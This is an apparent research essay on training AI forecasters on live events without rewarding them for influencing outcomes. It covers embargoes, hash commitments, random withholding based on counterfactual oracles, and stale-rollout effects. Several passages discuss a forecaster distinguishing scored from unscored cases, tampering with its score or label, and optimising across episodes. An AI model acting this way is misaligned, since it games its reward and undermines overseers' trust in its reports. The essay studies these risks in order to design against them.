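The measured losses in performance come from limiting what the forecaster can read. In his thesis, Levy also trained models of three sizes to match market prices using short, fixed news summaries. All three stopped improving at about the same level, which suggests that the information in the summaries was limiting them. One summary wrongly implied that a ceasefire question had already resolved YES, and a trained model answered 100% when the market price was below 1%. The amount Mantic's model gained from training also depended heavily on the research supplied to it.

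The choice of sources can matter more than the choice of model. In *ForecastGym*, switching the search service changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the models tested. Where models trailed the market most, missing public information explained nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading did. Afifi and colleagues found that hiding the market price worsened Brier scores by about 0.04 for their own model and by 0.055 to 0.075 for leading models.

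Levy compared live and archived tools more directly and found that the trained model forecast better with simple live tools than with the archived versions it had trained on. Both sets were for finding information, so the gap reflects what the archives lacked, not a loss of write access.

Live training can avoid much of this drawback. While an event is undecided, a search can't return its outcome, so the forecaster can read the live web, as it does in FutureWorld. The developer can then save the search results and train only the prediction step, as EvoForesight does. The model is then no longer trained to search, but this may matter little, since AlphaBet gained far more from judging its evidence better than from finding better articles.

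There is no comparable evidence that removing the ability to write makes forecasters less accurate. None of the three designs let its model post, buy or send messages, so their results don't show what those abilities would add. Forecasters can apparently match a market without acting on the world. Wang and colleagues gave agents tools to search and read, and the best three scored slightly better than the market on 54 Polymarket questions.

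Some questions would still be easier to answer by contacting someone, for example by phoning the restaurant to ask how many tables are free. A person can make that call before the rollouts begin and include the answer in every rollout. The call might slightly affect the restaurant, but no rollout would earn a reward for making it.

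## Withholding live forecasts, for good or until the event resolves

Once a forecaster's tools can only read, it can still change an event mainly through people who see its forecast. Withholding the forecast prevents this no matter how strongly those people would have reacted, so the developer doesn't have to estimate β or rely on a screen. Turtel and colleagues could take it for granted that outcomes were independent of forecasts because they used past events. In live training, withholding forecasts is the most direct way to secure that independence.

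A developer can withhold forecasts permanently or place them under an embargo until their questions resolve.

### FutureWorld's daily cycle

FutureWorld is the clearest published example of live training. At 20:00 each day, the pipeline gives the forecaster questions that should resolve the next day. The forecaster searches the web at least once and states a probability, and the pipeline stores the whole rollout without a reward. At 20:30 the following day, it looks up the outcomes, assigns rewards and updates the weights with GRPO.

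Each day, the pipeline keeps 500 questions from a pool of about 2,047 and runs four rollouts on each. It discards the 35.65% of these whose outcomes it can't retrieve on time, which leaves about 322 questions and 1,287 rollouts a day that receive a reward.

Han and colleagues trained three small open models this way for eight days. They tested the original and the eight daily versions of each model on the same 500 questions on the same day, so neither easier questions nor fresher news can explain the differences. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from one version to the next. Some of this gain may come from learning the required answer format, because a rollout without a valid probability receives the worst possible reward. But the trained models also improved on multiple-choice and numerical questions, which were not in their training, and some of them beat GPT-5.4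 with web search.

The forecasts are stored for about a day before they earn a reward. Han and colleagues don't say who can read them during that time, and their rule that questions must be "safe for public release" doesn't cover the forecasts. An auditor would need a written rule about access, because the same software would run just as well if a public dashboard displayed the forecasts.

### Training on questions that no user asked

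The simplest arrangement is never to release a forecast used for training. The developer can still run a product if the pipeline never trains on users' questions and instead trains on surplus questions, whose forecasts nobody outside the pipeline sees. FutureWorld leaves about 1,550 acceptable questions unused every day, so a similar pipeline could serve a fair number of users without running short of training data.

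Developers have to make the split by event instead of by question. If a user asks who will win a match and the pipeline trains on the number of goals, the forecast released to the user may still affect that number. In EvoForesight, Chen and colleagues give each question two identifiers, one for the event and one for the outcome it asks about. A developer with such records can put every question about an event on the same side of the split, and should do so before the first rollout.

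Users will sometimes ask about an event that the developer has already assigned to training. The developer can decline to answer until the event resolves, or answer and remove the event from training. Answering is better for users, but it steadily removes the events they ask about most from the training data.

The larger drawback is that surplus questions may differ from the ones users ask. FutureWorld's questions come from public websites and resolve within a day, while a paying customer may want to know whether a supplier will still be in business next year. Training on the wrong kind of question can make forecasts worse. Ye and colleagues' base model, for example, got worse at betting-market questions after training on news-based ones.

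There is also evidence that practice on some kinds of questions improves forecasts on others. FutureWorld's models improved on question formats they hadn't trained on. EvoForesight's library of written lessons cut the average percentage error on numerical questions in unfamiliar domains from 3.40% to 2.31%, but the lessons didn't change the model's weights, so they are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. Neither result shows whether practice on next-day questions helps with distant ones, and time horizon is probably the biggest difference between surplus questions and a customer's.

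The developer can correct a mismatch in topics more easily. Suppose 60% of users' questions are political but only 10% of the surplus is. Giving political questions more weight in a batch of 500 would restore the balance, but 50 questions would then carry 60% of the weight, and the batch would be about as informative as 132 equally weighted questions. Selecting a larger share of political questions from the full pool works better. If 10% of the 2,047 candidates are political, the developer can take all 205 and add 137 others, making a batch of 342 that is 60% political.

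Scores on users' questions would show how much mismatch remains. The developer can look at these scores after the questions resolve but must not use them to choose between versions of the model.

### Putting forecasts under embargo

An embargo lets the developer train on any question, including those that users care about, and eventually publish every forecast. A workable procedure has six steps:

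1. Before the first rollout, record the question, its resolution rules and the fact that its forecasts are under embargo.
2. Write every rollout straight to an encrypted store that staff cannot read.
3. Publish a cryptographic commitment to the day's forecasts.
4. Have the resolver determine the outcome without access to the store.
5. After a set period for objections, open the store to the training program, which computes the rewards.
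6. Release the forecasts.

The organisation's own staff count as readers if they can act on what they see. Suppose a bank's AI forecaster gives an 80% chance that a company will miss a debt payment. The bank's lending team sees the forecast and refuses the company a new loan, and the company then misses the payment. Although no one outside the bank saw the forecast, it helped to cause the missed payment that determined the forecaster's reward.

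Engineers need to inspect rollouts to find faults, but they can use rollouts whose questions have already resolved. In a one-day cycle, these are the previous day's rollouts. Engineers can also monitor statistics that don't reveal individual forecasts, such as the share of rollouts that end in a valid probability.

For the second step, a separate service can keep the encryption key and release it only when it receives a recorded outcome. Any emergency access should require two people and leave a log entry that neither can delete. Encryption achieves little, though, if staff can ask the same model the same question and get roughly the same forecast. The embargo therefore has to cover use of the model as well as the stored files, and a public product has to decline embargoed questions.

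### Platforms that already hide forecasts

Some forecasting platforms hide forecasts while questions are open. Metaculus' *FAQ* says the site hides the community's combined prediction for a while after a question opens, because the first few predictions might bias later ones. In a 2024 tournament for AI forecasters, Metaculus also hid each bot's written reasoning from its competitors until the question closed, then published it.

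A Metaculus question closes to forecasts at least an hour before its expected resolution, and sometimes much earlier. People who read the bots' reasoning between closing and resolution could still act on it. A developer who copies this arrangement for live training should delay the release until after resolution.

The best evidence on the effects of hiding forecasts comes from Estimize, a site where people predict company earnings. Da and Huang (2019) found that users who looked at more public information before forecasting gave less weight to what they knew privately. Their own forecasts became more accurate, but the group's combined forecast became less accurate. According to Notre Dame's Mendoza School of Business, the combined forecast beat Wall Street's 64% of the time when users couldn't see one another's estimates and 57% of the time when they could. Estimize switched to hidden estimates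 in 2015.

Both platforms hid forecasts to protect forecasters from one another, and neither gives influence on the event as a reason. Their experience shows that hiding forecasts is practical, but not whether doing so reduces their effect on outcomes.

The concern about independence does apply to live training. FutureWorld lets its forecaster read betting sites. If the developer released forecasts and traders acted on them, the forecaster could read the new market prices in later rollouts and treat its own earlier forecasts as outside evidence. Withholding the forecasts also prevents this feedback loop.

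### Proving when a forecast was made

If a developer embargoes a forecast until after the event, outsiders can't tell whether it was really made beforehand. Chen and colleagues solved this problem for their forecasts of the 2026 Nobel Prizes by posting each one on X before the announcement. A post is unlikely to sway a Nobel committee, but if readers could change the outcome, posting the forecast early to prove its date could allow the influence that the embargo is meant to prevent.

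A *cryptographic commitment* proves that a forecast was made before the event without revealing it early. The developer runs the forecast through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one digit of the forecast changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint. The developer publishes the fingerprint before the event and the forecast afterwards. Anyone can then compute the forecast's fingerprint and check that it matches the published one.

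The text must also include a long random string. Without one, a reader could work out the forecast by trying all 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100 and checking which one produced the matching fingerprint. A random string of 256 bits makes this infeasible, and the developer reveals it along with the forecast.

A dishonest developer could publish separate commitments to forecasts of 20%, 50% and 80% and later reveal only the best. To prevent this, the developer should publish one commitment a day that covers every rollout, in a place where nobody can backdate it. EvoForesight, for example, listed the eventual Nobel physics laureate, Francis Halzen, in one of three runs, with a probability of about 1%, so reporting that run alone would have overstated its success.

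One fingerprint can cover a whole day's forecasts even if the questions resolve on different dates. The developer computes a fingerprint for each forecast, pairs the fingerprints, computes a fingerprint of each pair, and repeats until one remains. This structure is called a *Merkle tree*. To reveal one forecast out of 500, the developer publishes it with its random string and the nine other fingerprints needed to recompute the final one. The other forecasts stay secret.

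An auditor can use a commitment to verify that the forecast existed before the outcome and hasn't changed since, but not that nobody read it in the meantime. Evidence for that has to come from the access controls and their logs.

### Late and disputed outcomes

The embargo should lift when the outcome is final, which may not be on the expected date. If the developer publishes a forecast while people are still arguing about the result, the forecast may influence the label. Metaculus sometimes resolves an election question on the first media call and changes the resolution if the final count disagrees. A training pipeline can wait for the final count instead. Changing a label after the weight update doesn't undo what the model learned from it.

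Related questions may need to share an embargo. Suppose a developer asks the model whether a law will pass by the end of June and whether it will pass by the end of September. If June ends without a vote, the first question resolves NO, but legislators could still infer from its forecast and reasoning what the model expects by September. The developer should withhold the forecasts and reasoning for both questions until the second resolves.

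Some questions never get a clear answer. Metaculus calls a question "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, and "annuls" it if its wording no longer fits events. It doesn't score either kind. A training pipeline can also leave these questions unscored, as long as whoever makes that decision can't see the forecast or the score it would receive.

Discarding late questions can also bias the training data. Metaculus gives the example of a question asking whether any prediction market would lose its users at least $1 million before 2023. One news report could have been enough to resolve it YES, but resolving it NO would have taken an enormous amount of research. Metaculus annuls questions like this even if the event happens. Otherwise only YES outcomes would be scored, and forecasters would learn to lean towards YES.

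Discarding questions could have a similar effect in FutureWorld. Suppose the events in its questions happen 30% of the time, and the pipeline finds the outcome by the deadline for 90% of those that happen and 55% of those that don't. It would then discard about 35% of questions, close to the share it actually discarded, and the event would have happened in 41% of the questions that remained. A model trained on those questions would learn to overstate probabilities. Han and colleagues don't report how often the events in discarded questions happened, so the size of any real bias is unknown.

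The remedy is to keep late questions under embargo and check again for their outcomes. Han and colleagues already wait longer in FutureWorld's separate daily benchmark, where they collect outcomes two days after releasing the questions so that more of them resolve. They leave longer waits in training to future work. A developer could check for outcomes every day for a month, then discard the questions that are still unresolved and report how many came from each source.

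### What the wait costs

Live training has to wait for the outcome whether or not anyone sees the forecast, so an embargo adds no delay beyond the objection period. Its main drawback is that users get each forecast too late to act on it.

Withholding forecasts until the event resolves has only small drawbacks for next-day questions. The model learns from its forecasts a day later, and users lose one day's notice of events that they often could do little about. For 90-day questions, the model receives its first rewards after three months. A shop that wants to know in January how much stock to order for April receives its forecast in April, too late to use. The shop can only add the forecast to the model's track record, which may help it decide how far to trust the forecasts that the developer does release.

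The table shows how the effects of the wait accumulate in a pipeline of FutureWorld's size, with 500 new questions a day and four rollouts on each. The assumed rate of about ten weight updates a day comes from dividing 322 scored questions into batches of 32.

| Time to resolution | Rollouts waiting in storage | Updates between a rollout and its reward | Rounds of feedback a year |
|---|---|---|---|
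| 1 day | 2,000 | 10 | 365 |
| 7 days | 14,000 | 70 | 52 |
| 30 days | 60,000 | 300 | 12 |
| 90 days | 180,000 | 900 | 4 |

After the initial wait, rewards arrive at the same daily rate in every row. But a model that forecasts 90 days ahead can complete only four successive rounds a year of making a forecast, seeing the result and learning from it. Chen and colleagues also note that questions lasting months make each round of improvement "slow and costly".

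Given these drawbacks, it may be better to withhold forecasts on short questions until the questions resolve, and to release forecasts on long questions but not train on them. The model can still practise longer forecasts on questions that have already resolved, since several months of past events is enough time for a 90-day question.

### Rollouts from an outdated model

Delayed rewards also cause a technical problem. GRPO adjusts the probability of text the model wrote, and it works best if the current model would still write something similar. A rollout becomes *stale* as other updates change the model during the wait for its reward. For each token (a word or part of a word), GRPO measures this change by dividing the probability under the current model by the probability when the token was written. If this ratio moves too far from 1, usually outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, GRPO limits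 or ignores the token's effect, which is called clipping.

Even with FutureWorld's one-day cycle, the rollouts are somewhat stale, though the models still improved. Each evening's new rollouts start at 20:00, half an hour before the model learns from the previous day's outcomes, so the model has been updated about ten times by the time their own rewards arrive.

In experiments on other tasks, results differ on how much staleness is safe. In *DORA* (2026), responses from a slightly older model seemed less successful, at 55.6% against 58.9%, but the gap disappeared after adjusting for problem difficulty. In *ECHO-2* (2026), delays of up to six steps kept results within about 5% of training without delay, while a delay of eleven could make standard GRPO unstable. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that accuracy fell for every algorithm tested as the number of updates per batch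 of rollouts rose from 4 to 16. But *RLAX* (2025) found similar progress per step with staleness limits of 16 and 32, and recommends trial runs because the effect depends on the task.

A 90-day wait is far outside this range. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) reports the closest test, which trained models on mathematics problems with 1,024 updates per batch of rollouts. With the usual clipping, the algorithm ignored more and more of the text, and accuracy levelled off early. With much looser clipping, the model learned quickly and then collapsed, because the algorithm kept pushing down the probability of low-scoring responses that the current model had already become very unlikely to write. Ignoring these responses prevented the collapse, and the modified method matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models.

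This is encouraging for long embargoes, but the setup isn't quite the same. In Tian and colleagues' method, each batch is fresh at first and becomes stale as training proceeds, whereas in a 90-day pipeline, every rollout is already about 900 updates old when the model first learns from it. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) tested a closer case, in which responses came from any of the last several model versions. With 30 versions of delay, ordinary policy gradients and PPO stalled at errors about ten times as high as those of a method that gives less weight to failures the current model would rarely repeat. Neither experiment used forecasting, where the reward for a single event depends heavily on chance.

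Smaller training steps could in principle keep training stable despite the delay. *ECHO-2* cites an analysis in which the largest stable step shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay. If that held over such a long range, increasing the delay from 10 updates to 900 would require steps about one ninetieth of the size, and the model would hardly learn. A developer could instead grade the model's research process while waiting for outcomes, as Chai and colleagues do, but training would then depend on the quality of the grader.

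EvoForesight avoids stale rollouts because its current model makes new predictions from the saved evidence after the question resolves. The original forecast must still stay under embargo.

When a question takes a long time to resolve, this method leaks information about the outcome through the model's weights. Suppose the pipeline saves evidence in March for a question about the oil price in June, then trains the model daily on next-day oil prices. By June, the model has learned roughly where the price went, so it benefits from hindsight when it forecasts from the March evidence. Chen and colleagues' questions resolve within a day, which leaves little time for such leakage. For a 90-day question, the developer would have to keep closely related short questions out of training until the 90-day question resolves.

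## Scoring only a random sample of withheld forecasts

An embargo makes every user wait for a forecast, whereas withholding a small random sample of forecasts makes only a few users wait. For each question, the pipeline records the model's forecast and then makes a random draw. With a small probability ε (epsilon), say 10%, it hides the forecast from everyone until the question resolves, then scores it automatically and trains the model on the result. Otherwise it releases the forecast immediately and never scores it.

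The design adapts the *counterfactual oracle* of AI safety researchers Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions, and theirs is counterfactual because it answers as if nobody would read the answer.

### Why readers' reactions earn nothing

The reward for a forecast p is

R = 1[withheld] × S(p, outcome),

where 1[withheld] is 1 if the pipeline withheld the forecast and 0 if it released it, and S is a proper score such as one minus the Brier score. Readers can react only to a released forecast, and a released forecast earns 0 whatever happens next. The expected reward is therefore ε times the expected score of a withheld forecast. Nobody saw that forecast, so the event's probability is q whatever the model reported, and a proper score makes q the best report.

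In the concert example, where β = 0.2 and every forecast is released, the best-scoring forecast was 0.233 instead of the honest 0.30. With random withholding at ε = 10%, the honest forecast scores 0.1 × (1 − 0.2100) = 0.0790 on average, and 0.233 scores 0.1 × (1 − 0.2145) = 0.0786. The honest forecast scores best at any β, because β no longer affects the score. The choice of baseline doesn't matter either, so PPO is as safe here as GRPO.

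Leaving released questions out of the weight update is better than giving them a reward of zero. FutureWorld's rewards run from −1 to 0, so a zero means a perfect forecast. An algorithm that subtracts a running average of rewards would reinforce every released rollout, however accurate its forecast was, which adds noise to training.

### What the draw must satisfy

The model must not be able to predict which forecasts will be withheld. If the pipeline withheld every tenth question, a model that detected the pattern could forecast carefully on those and report anything on the rest, which are never scored. Paul Christiano points out in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that an unpredictable draw guarantees that the model can't treat scored and unscored cases differently. He doubts that researchers will ever need cryptographic random numbers for this. But they are easy to generate,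 and if the developer publishes a commitment to the random seed beforehand and reveals the seed later, an auditor can check that nobody chose which forecasts to withhold.

The pipeline should make one random draw per event to decide whether to withhold all forecasts of it. If it released one of four rollouts and scored the other three, readers' reactions to the released forecast could still change the outcome that determines the others' rewards. Asking a question again can cause the same problem. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes expect operators to want every answer and therefore to reword questions whose answers were withheld. If each request got a new draw at ε = 10%, the second request would release a forecast nine times in ten. The developer should therefore store the draw with the event and apply it to every version of the question.

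The withheld forecast must also stay hidden until the question resolves, which requires the same storage and access rules as an embargo. Users may notice that a forecast is missing and react, but their reaction is the same whatever the forecast was, so it doesn't favour one forecast over another.

Random withholding covers only influence through readers, so the forecaster still needs read-only tools.

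### Wei Dai's reading, and its critics

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, translated the design into ordinary machine learning. It has four parts:

- Training is supervised, which means that a simple formula compares the model's output with a correct answer, or label.
- The labels are independent. Whoever produces them may see the question but not the model's output.
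- Learning is online, so the model keeps training after deployment and can adjust as the world changes.
- The developer selects the training episodes at random.

Forecasting pipelines use reinforcement learning, but they come close to this description when the reward is a fixed formula applied to a stored outcome.

A developer can apply the same idea to a model that has no reward and only predicts the next item in a sequence. On random occasions, the developer erases the model's prediction unread and adds an erasure marker to the sequence before the next observation. To get a prediction for use, the developer asks the model what would follow the marker. The model then predicts what would happen if nobody saw its prediction. For a language model, the marker could be a line in the prompt saying that nobody will read the forecast before the event. The line must also appear when the forecast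 will be released, or the model could tell which forecasts are scored.

In the comments on the post, Alex Turner objected that a physical computer calculates the score, and that a capable enough model might tamper with it. Christiano replied that gradient descent doesn't train a model to do this, so the worry belongs under *inner alignment*, the problem of whether a model pursues the objective it was trained on. Wei Dai accepted this but found the problem harder than expected. A model that tries to match the label and a model that tries to get a good computed score behave identically until one of them has a chance to cheat. Even the first might try to change the label. A safe model would have to ignore any influence it has on the label, and Wei Dai called such a model a rather unnatural kind of agent.

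Another objection in the same thread is that a released forecast, though not scored itself, might make next week's withheld questions easier to predict. Christiano answered that most commonly used algorithms optimise the reward within each episode, not across episodes. Evan Hubinger replied that training could still produce a model that optimises for later episodes, and that some methods select for this directly, such as training many versions of a model and copying the most successful. A developer who keeps whichever forecasting checkpoint scored best over the past month is doing something similar.

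For today's forecasters, these objections matter less than the engineering conditions that the random draw must meet. The objections become more serious as models get better at planning, and random withholding doesn't address them.

### Training on the questions users ask

Unlike surplus questions, the questions scored under random withholding are a random sample of the questions users ask. If 60% of users' questions are political, about 19 of every 32 scored questions will be too, give or take three. When users change what they ask about, the mix of scored questions changes with it.

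Random withholding also has an advantage over training on past events. As Rubi and Johannes point out, a model trained on past events could predict the world either with its own influence or without it once people read its forecasts. Random withholding trains the model on questions where release was likely but didn't happen, so it learns to forecast as if no one will read the forecast, even when someone probably will.

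### The cost in training data

Scoring only a random sample leaves much less training data. Han and colleagues could score about 322 questions a day in FutureWorld. At ε = 10%, they could score only about 32 a day, so their eight days of training would take about 80 days.

| ε | Forecasts withheld per day, of 500 | Scored per day | Days to match eight days of full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 3 | 800 |
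| 5% | 25 | 16 | 160 |
| 10% | 50 | 32 | 80 |
| 25% | 125 | 80 | 32 |
| 50% | 250 | 161 | 16 |
| 100% (full embargo) | 500 | 322 | 8 |

Training progress also becomes harder to measure. If 32 forecasts are honest and all equal 0.30, their average Brier score has a standard error of about 0.03. That is as large as the whole improvement from Thinking Machines' example recipe, so the developer would have to pool weeks of scores to tell whether training was working.

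Scoring only the withheld questions has two small compensating benefits. First, released questions need only one rollout each, because the pipeline never compares their rollouts within a group. With four rollouts on each withheld question, 500 questions need about 650 rollouts instead of 2,000, provided the extra rollouts use exactly the same prompt as the first. Second, rollouts become stale more slowly. With 32 scored questions a day, the model gets about one weight update a day instead of ten, so it changes about 90 times instead of 900 before a 90-day question resolves. Even 90 updates is more than most experiments on stale rollouts support.

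### Choosing ε

The closest worked example of choosing ε comes from medicine. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) studies ASPRE, a score that estimates a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous blood-pressure disorder. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which lowers their risk, so data on these women understate the risk they would have faced without it. The paper proposes leaving a random *holdout set* of patients without a score and updating the score on those patients alone.

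With N patients, of whom n are in the holdout set, the total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

Here k₁ is the average loss for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average loss for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n people. A larger holdout set makes the score more accurate but leaves more people without it. If the loss from inaccuracy falls in proportion to 1/n, the best n grows with the square root of N. For ASPRE, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend a holdout set of around 10,000.

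The same formula works for forecasts. Suppose a service answers 15,000 questions a month, and a user loses one unit of value when a forecast is withheld. Suppose also that after the model trains on 1,500 withheld questions, its errors lose users 0.1 units per released forecast. The total loss is then lowest, at 2,850 units, when the service withholds 1,500 forecasts, or 10%. Withholding 1% would lose 15,000 units, nearly all from errors, and withholding half would lose 7,650, nearly all from missing forecasts. If the service grew to 60,000 questions a month, the best number to withhold would double to 3,000, but the best share, ε, would halve to 5%. Large services can therefore withhold a smaller share than small ones.

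These figures probably overstate the best ε for a language model. The medical formula assumes the developer fits each new score from scratch, but a forecaster already trained on past events has less to learn from live ones. The developer can estimate how fast errors fall by training on resolved question sets of different sizes. The harm from a missing forecast is harder to estimate, and users are the best people to ask about it.

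ε can also vary between questions. Suppose 100 of the day's 500 questions are important, and the developer withholds 2% of those and 12% of the rest. That again withholds 50 forecasts, but on average only two of them are important. To restore the original mix, the pipeline weights each scored question by 1/ε, so an important one counts for 50 and an ordinary one for about 8. The two important questions then carry a fifth of the total weight, and the batch is about as informative as 30 equally weighted questions.

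The withholding rate can depend on the question but must not depend on the forecast. Suppose a health agency insists on seeing any outbreak forecast of 60% or more, and the true chance is 70%. An honest forecast always goes to the agency and earns 0. A forecast of 59% is sometimes withheld and earns 0.078 on average at ε = 10%, so training teaches the model to forecast just below 60%. Leaving released questions out of the training update removes that incentive, but then training never corrects forecasts of 60% or more.

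### Questions on which nobody will withhold

An agency is unlikely to withhold a flood warning to collect training data. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues treat k₁ as infinite in such cases, so no holdout set is acceptable and users have to accept a less accurate score.

They also argue that giving everyone a score isn't automatically the ethical choice. A holdout set harms only the people in it, while an outdated or biased score harms everyone who relies on it. Under their assumptions, which include risks that change over time, the total harm with a holdout set grows more slowly than the population. Without one, it grows at least in proportion to the population, whether the hospital stops updating the score or updates it using data from patients whose treatment it guided. This argument is persuasive for tooth decay, where a patient loses little by missing one score, but much less so for floods,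 where withholding a single warning could lead to deaths.

For questions like the flood, the developer should set ε to zero, release every forecast and keep the outcomes out of live training. The model can still learn from past floods and from minor ones that threaten nobody. But its live training will include none of the questions that matter most, and weighting can't correct for the omission, because the weight, 1/ε, is undefined when ε is zero.

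Released forecasts that nobody seemed to act on may be a biased sample to train on. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn against the medical equivalent, using patients who received a score but no treatment. Those patients differ from the rest because doctors had reasons for not treating them. Likewise, people may have ignored a flood forecast because they could already see that the river was falling.

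### When release changes the probability

Withheld and released questions come from the same distribution, but their outcomes may not, because publishing a forecast can change what happens. Suppose a medicine has a 30% chance of running short if no forecast is published. If the forecaster publishes 30%, pharmacies order extra stock and the chance rises to 45%. Training on withheld forecasts teaches the model to answer 30%, which is 15 points too low once the forecast is published. The concert example did not have this problem because, by assumption, publishing 0.30 left the chance of a sell-out unchanged.

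Publishing 45% wouldn't necessarily be right either, because a higher forecast may cause more stockpiling. Suppose the chance of a shortage is 30% + 0.5p when the published forecast is p. Publishing 45% raises the chance to 52.5%. The only accurate forecast is 60%, which doubles the risk that existed before publication. Publishing 30% would be inaccurate, but it would lead to fewer shortages because the chance would rise only to 45%.

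With self-defeating forecasts, the error is in the opposite direction. If a traffic jam has a 70% chance unannounced, and publishing that forecast sends enough drivers elsewhere to cut the chance to 20%, the trained forecast is 50 points too high for its readers. The public record will also look poor, because released forecasts of 70% would average a Brier score of 0.41, worse than the 0.21 for the same forecasts when withheld. A developer who responds by training on the released outcomes would again reward the forecaster for influencing them.

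Whether the unreleased probability is the right one to use depends on the reader's decision. Someone deciding whether to prevent an event needs to know how likely it is without the extra effort. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give a deliberately exaggerated example of patients with a 60% risk of pre-eclampsia under ordinary care and a 2% risk if nearly all of them take aspirin. A score updated on the treated patients would report about 2%. Doctors would then relax, and the risk might rise to 70%, worse than with no score. The doctors need the 60% figure, which they can get from a holdout set. A clinic deciding whether to line up a substitute for a scarce medicine instead needs the 45% probability that applies after the pharmacies have read the forecast.

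The developer should therefore label each forecast as the chance of the event if nobody had published a forecast. Comparing outcomes on withheld and released questions estimates the average difference that releasing a forecast makes, and the same random draw lets an auditor measure influence. But other forecasts can remain public when one model's is withheld, so several forecasters trained this way could still learn from one another's released forecasts.

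### Random choices in decision markets

Economists reached a similar design through work on *decision markets*, in which experts bet on what would happen under each available action and a decision-maker uses the prices to choose one. Bets on the actions not taken are void.

Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager choosing between two software developers in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. The market gives A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and B an 80% chance. An expert believes the chances are really 70% and 80%. If the expert corrects only A's figure, the manager still hires B, and the expert earns nothing for the correction. If the expert also pushes B's figure below 70%, the manager hires A, and the expert is paid for being right about A.

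The remedy, as with conditional forecasts, is to choose partly at random and divide each score by the chance that the action had of being chosen. If the manager follows the market 95% of the time and hires the other candidate 5% of the time, a score on the unlikely hire is multiplied by 20. The chance and the multiplier cancel, so on average the expert gains equally from being right about either candidate and has no reason to steer the choice. Chen, Kash and colleagues proved that no scoring rule can make honesty strictly best in such a market unless every action has some chance of being chosen. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adds that the experts don't need to know the decision rule, as long as they trust it to give every action a chance. Without randomisation, the manager can get honest reports only of the recommended action's expected value, according to a 2020 result by Oesterheld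 and Conitzer cited in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026).

Randomisation also changes what conditional market prices measure. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the blogger Dynomight, compares conditional markets to observational studies of vitamin D, in which people with high levels die less often, but largely because they are richer and healthier to begin with. A market price can likewise reflect the circumstances in which someone would choose an action instead of the action's effect. Robin Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* replies that prices conditional on random decisions solve this. Withholding forecasts at random similarly ensures that their outcomes show what happens without release. If someone chose which forecasts to withhold, the outcomes could also reflect the sort of question that person prefers to keep quiet.

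Both designs become harder to run as the random choice becomes rarer. If the manager hires the less favoured candidate only 1% of the time, the multiplier is 100, and the market's worst possible loss grows without limit as that chance approaches zero. A forecasting pipeline with one fixed ε needs no multiplier, but a small ε leaves it with little data. Random choice is still easier for the developer to accept, because it only means leaving some users without a forecast, whereas the manager must sometimes hire the worse candidate.

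*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes a way for the manager to avoid choosing actions at random. Experts forecast observable proxies for the consequences of each action, and their scores don't depend on which action the manager takes. A similar arrangement might help with the flood warning that nobody will withhold. The pipeline could release the flood forecast and score only a forecast of rainfall upstream, which no reader can change. The model would then get live practice at predicting rain, but not at judging whether the town's defences will hold.

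## Keeping the model in training apart from the published model

Random withholding leaves some users without an answer. A developer who wants to answer everyone and still train on live events can run two versions of the model. The public uses a frozen *checkpoint*, a saved version whose weights no longer change. A copy trains on live questions, and nobody sees its forecasts until those questions resolve.

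Readers can react only to the published forecasts, but their reactions can change outcomes that the copy is also forecasting. The arrangement therefore needs a *separation rule*: no later checkpoint may be rewarded based on an outcome that a released forecast could have affected.

### Why two copies are not enough

Suppose dockworkers have a 40% chance of going on strike, and the published model forecasts 70%. Shipping companies divert cargo, negotiations get worse, and with β = 0.2 the chance rises to 46%. The training copy forecasts the same strike in private, and its reward depends on whether the strike happens. Over many similar disputes, the copy scores best by forecasting 46%, so its forecast includes a fifth of the published model's error. It can learn to do this without seeing the published forecast, because it started as the same model and can predict what that forecast would be.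 With β = 0.9, the copy would learn to forecast 67%, close to the published 70%.

It would be the same mistake to update the pre-eclampsia score using data from patients whom doctors had treated because of the score. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) calls this *naive updating*.

Training doesn't reward the copy for influencing the strike, since nobody reads its forecasts. But the developer will eventually publish the copy and train another one. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses this cycle. In its basic model, each new version predicts a *stable signal*, the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on any prediction, plus β times the previous version's prediction. In the strike example, the error fades quickly as the forecast falls from 70% to 46% to 41.2%.

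In other cases the forecasts move away from where they started. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) simulates companies whose profits respond to published forecasts. Each company earns 70% of what it would have earned with no forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 7.8 if the published forecast is 6. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained their model only on hidden forecasts, so it learned to predict 6. A model retrained on the public results would predict 7.8, which would raise the profit to 8.88, and by Hardt's formula repeated retraining would settle at 10.5. Each version would be more accurate than the last, even though none was rewarded for raising profits.

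Hardt also shows how to recover β from three successive versions if conditions stay the same. Here the predictions rise by 1.8 and then by 1.08, so β is 0.6 and the stable part of the profit is 4.2. But the company would earn 6 if nobody published a forecast, and nobody can work out that figure from public results alone.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested *context swapping*, which rotates learners through copies of an environment so that none stays in one copy long enough to benefit from changes it made there. This worked in two very simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender. It also assumes that the copies don't influence one another. A published forecaster and its training copy share one world, so the developer has to separate the events they forecast instead.

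### Three checkpoints and two questions

The following timeline shows how the rule applies to three checkpoints, A, B and C. The two questions are whether dockworkers will strike by 31 March and whether an airline will order new aircraft by the same date.

- **1 March:** The developer publishes A and starts training a copy of it.
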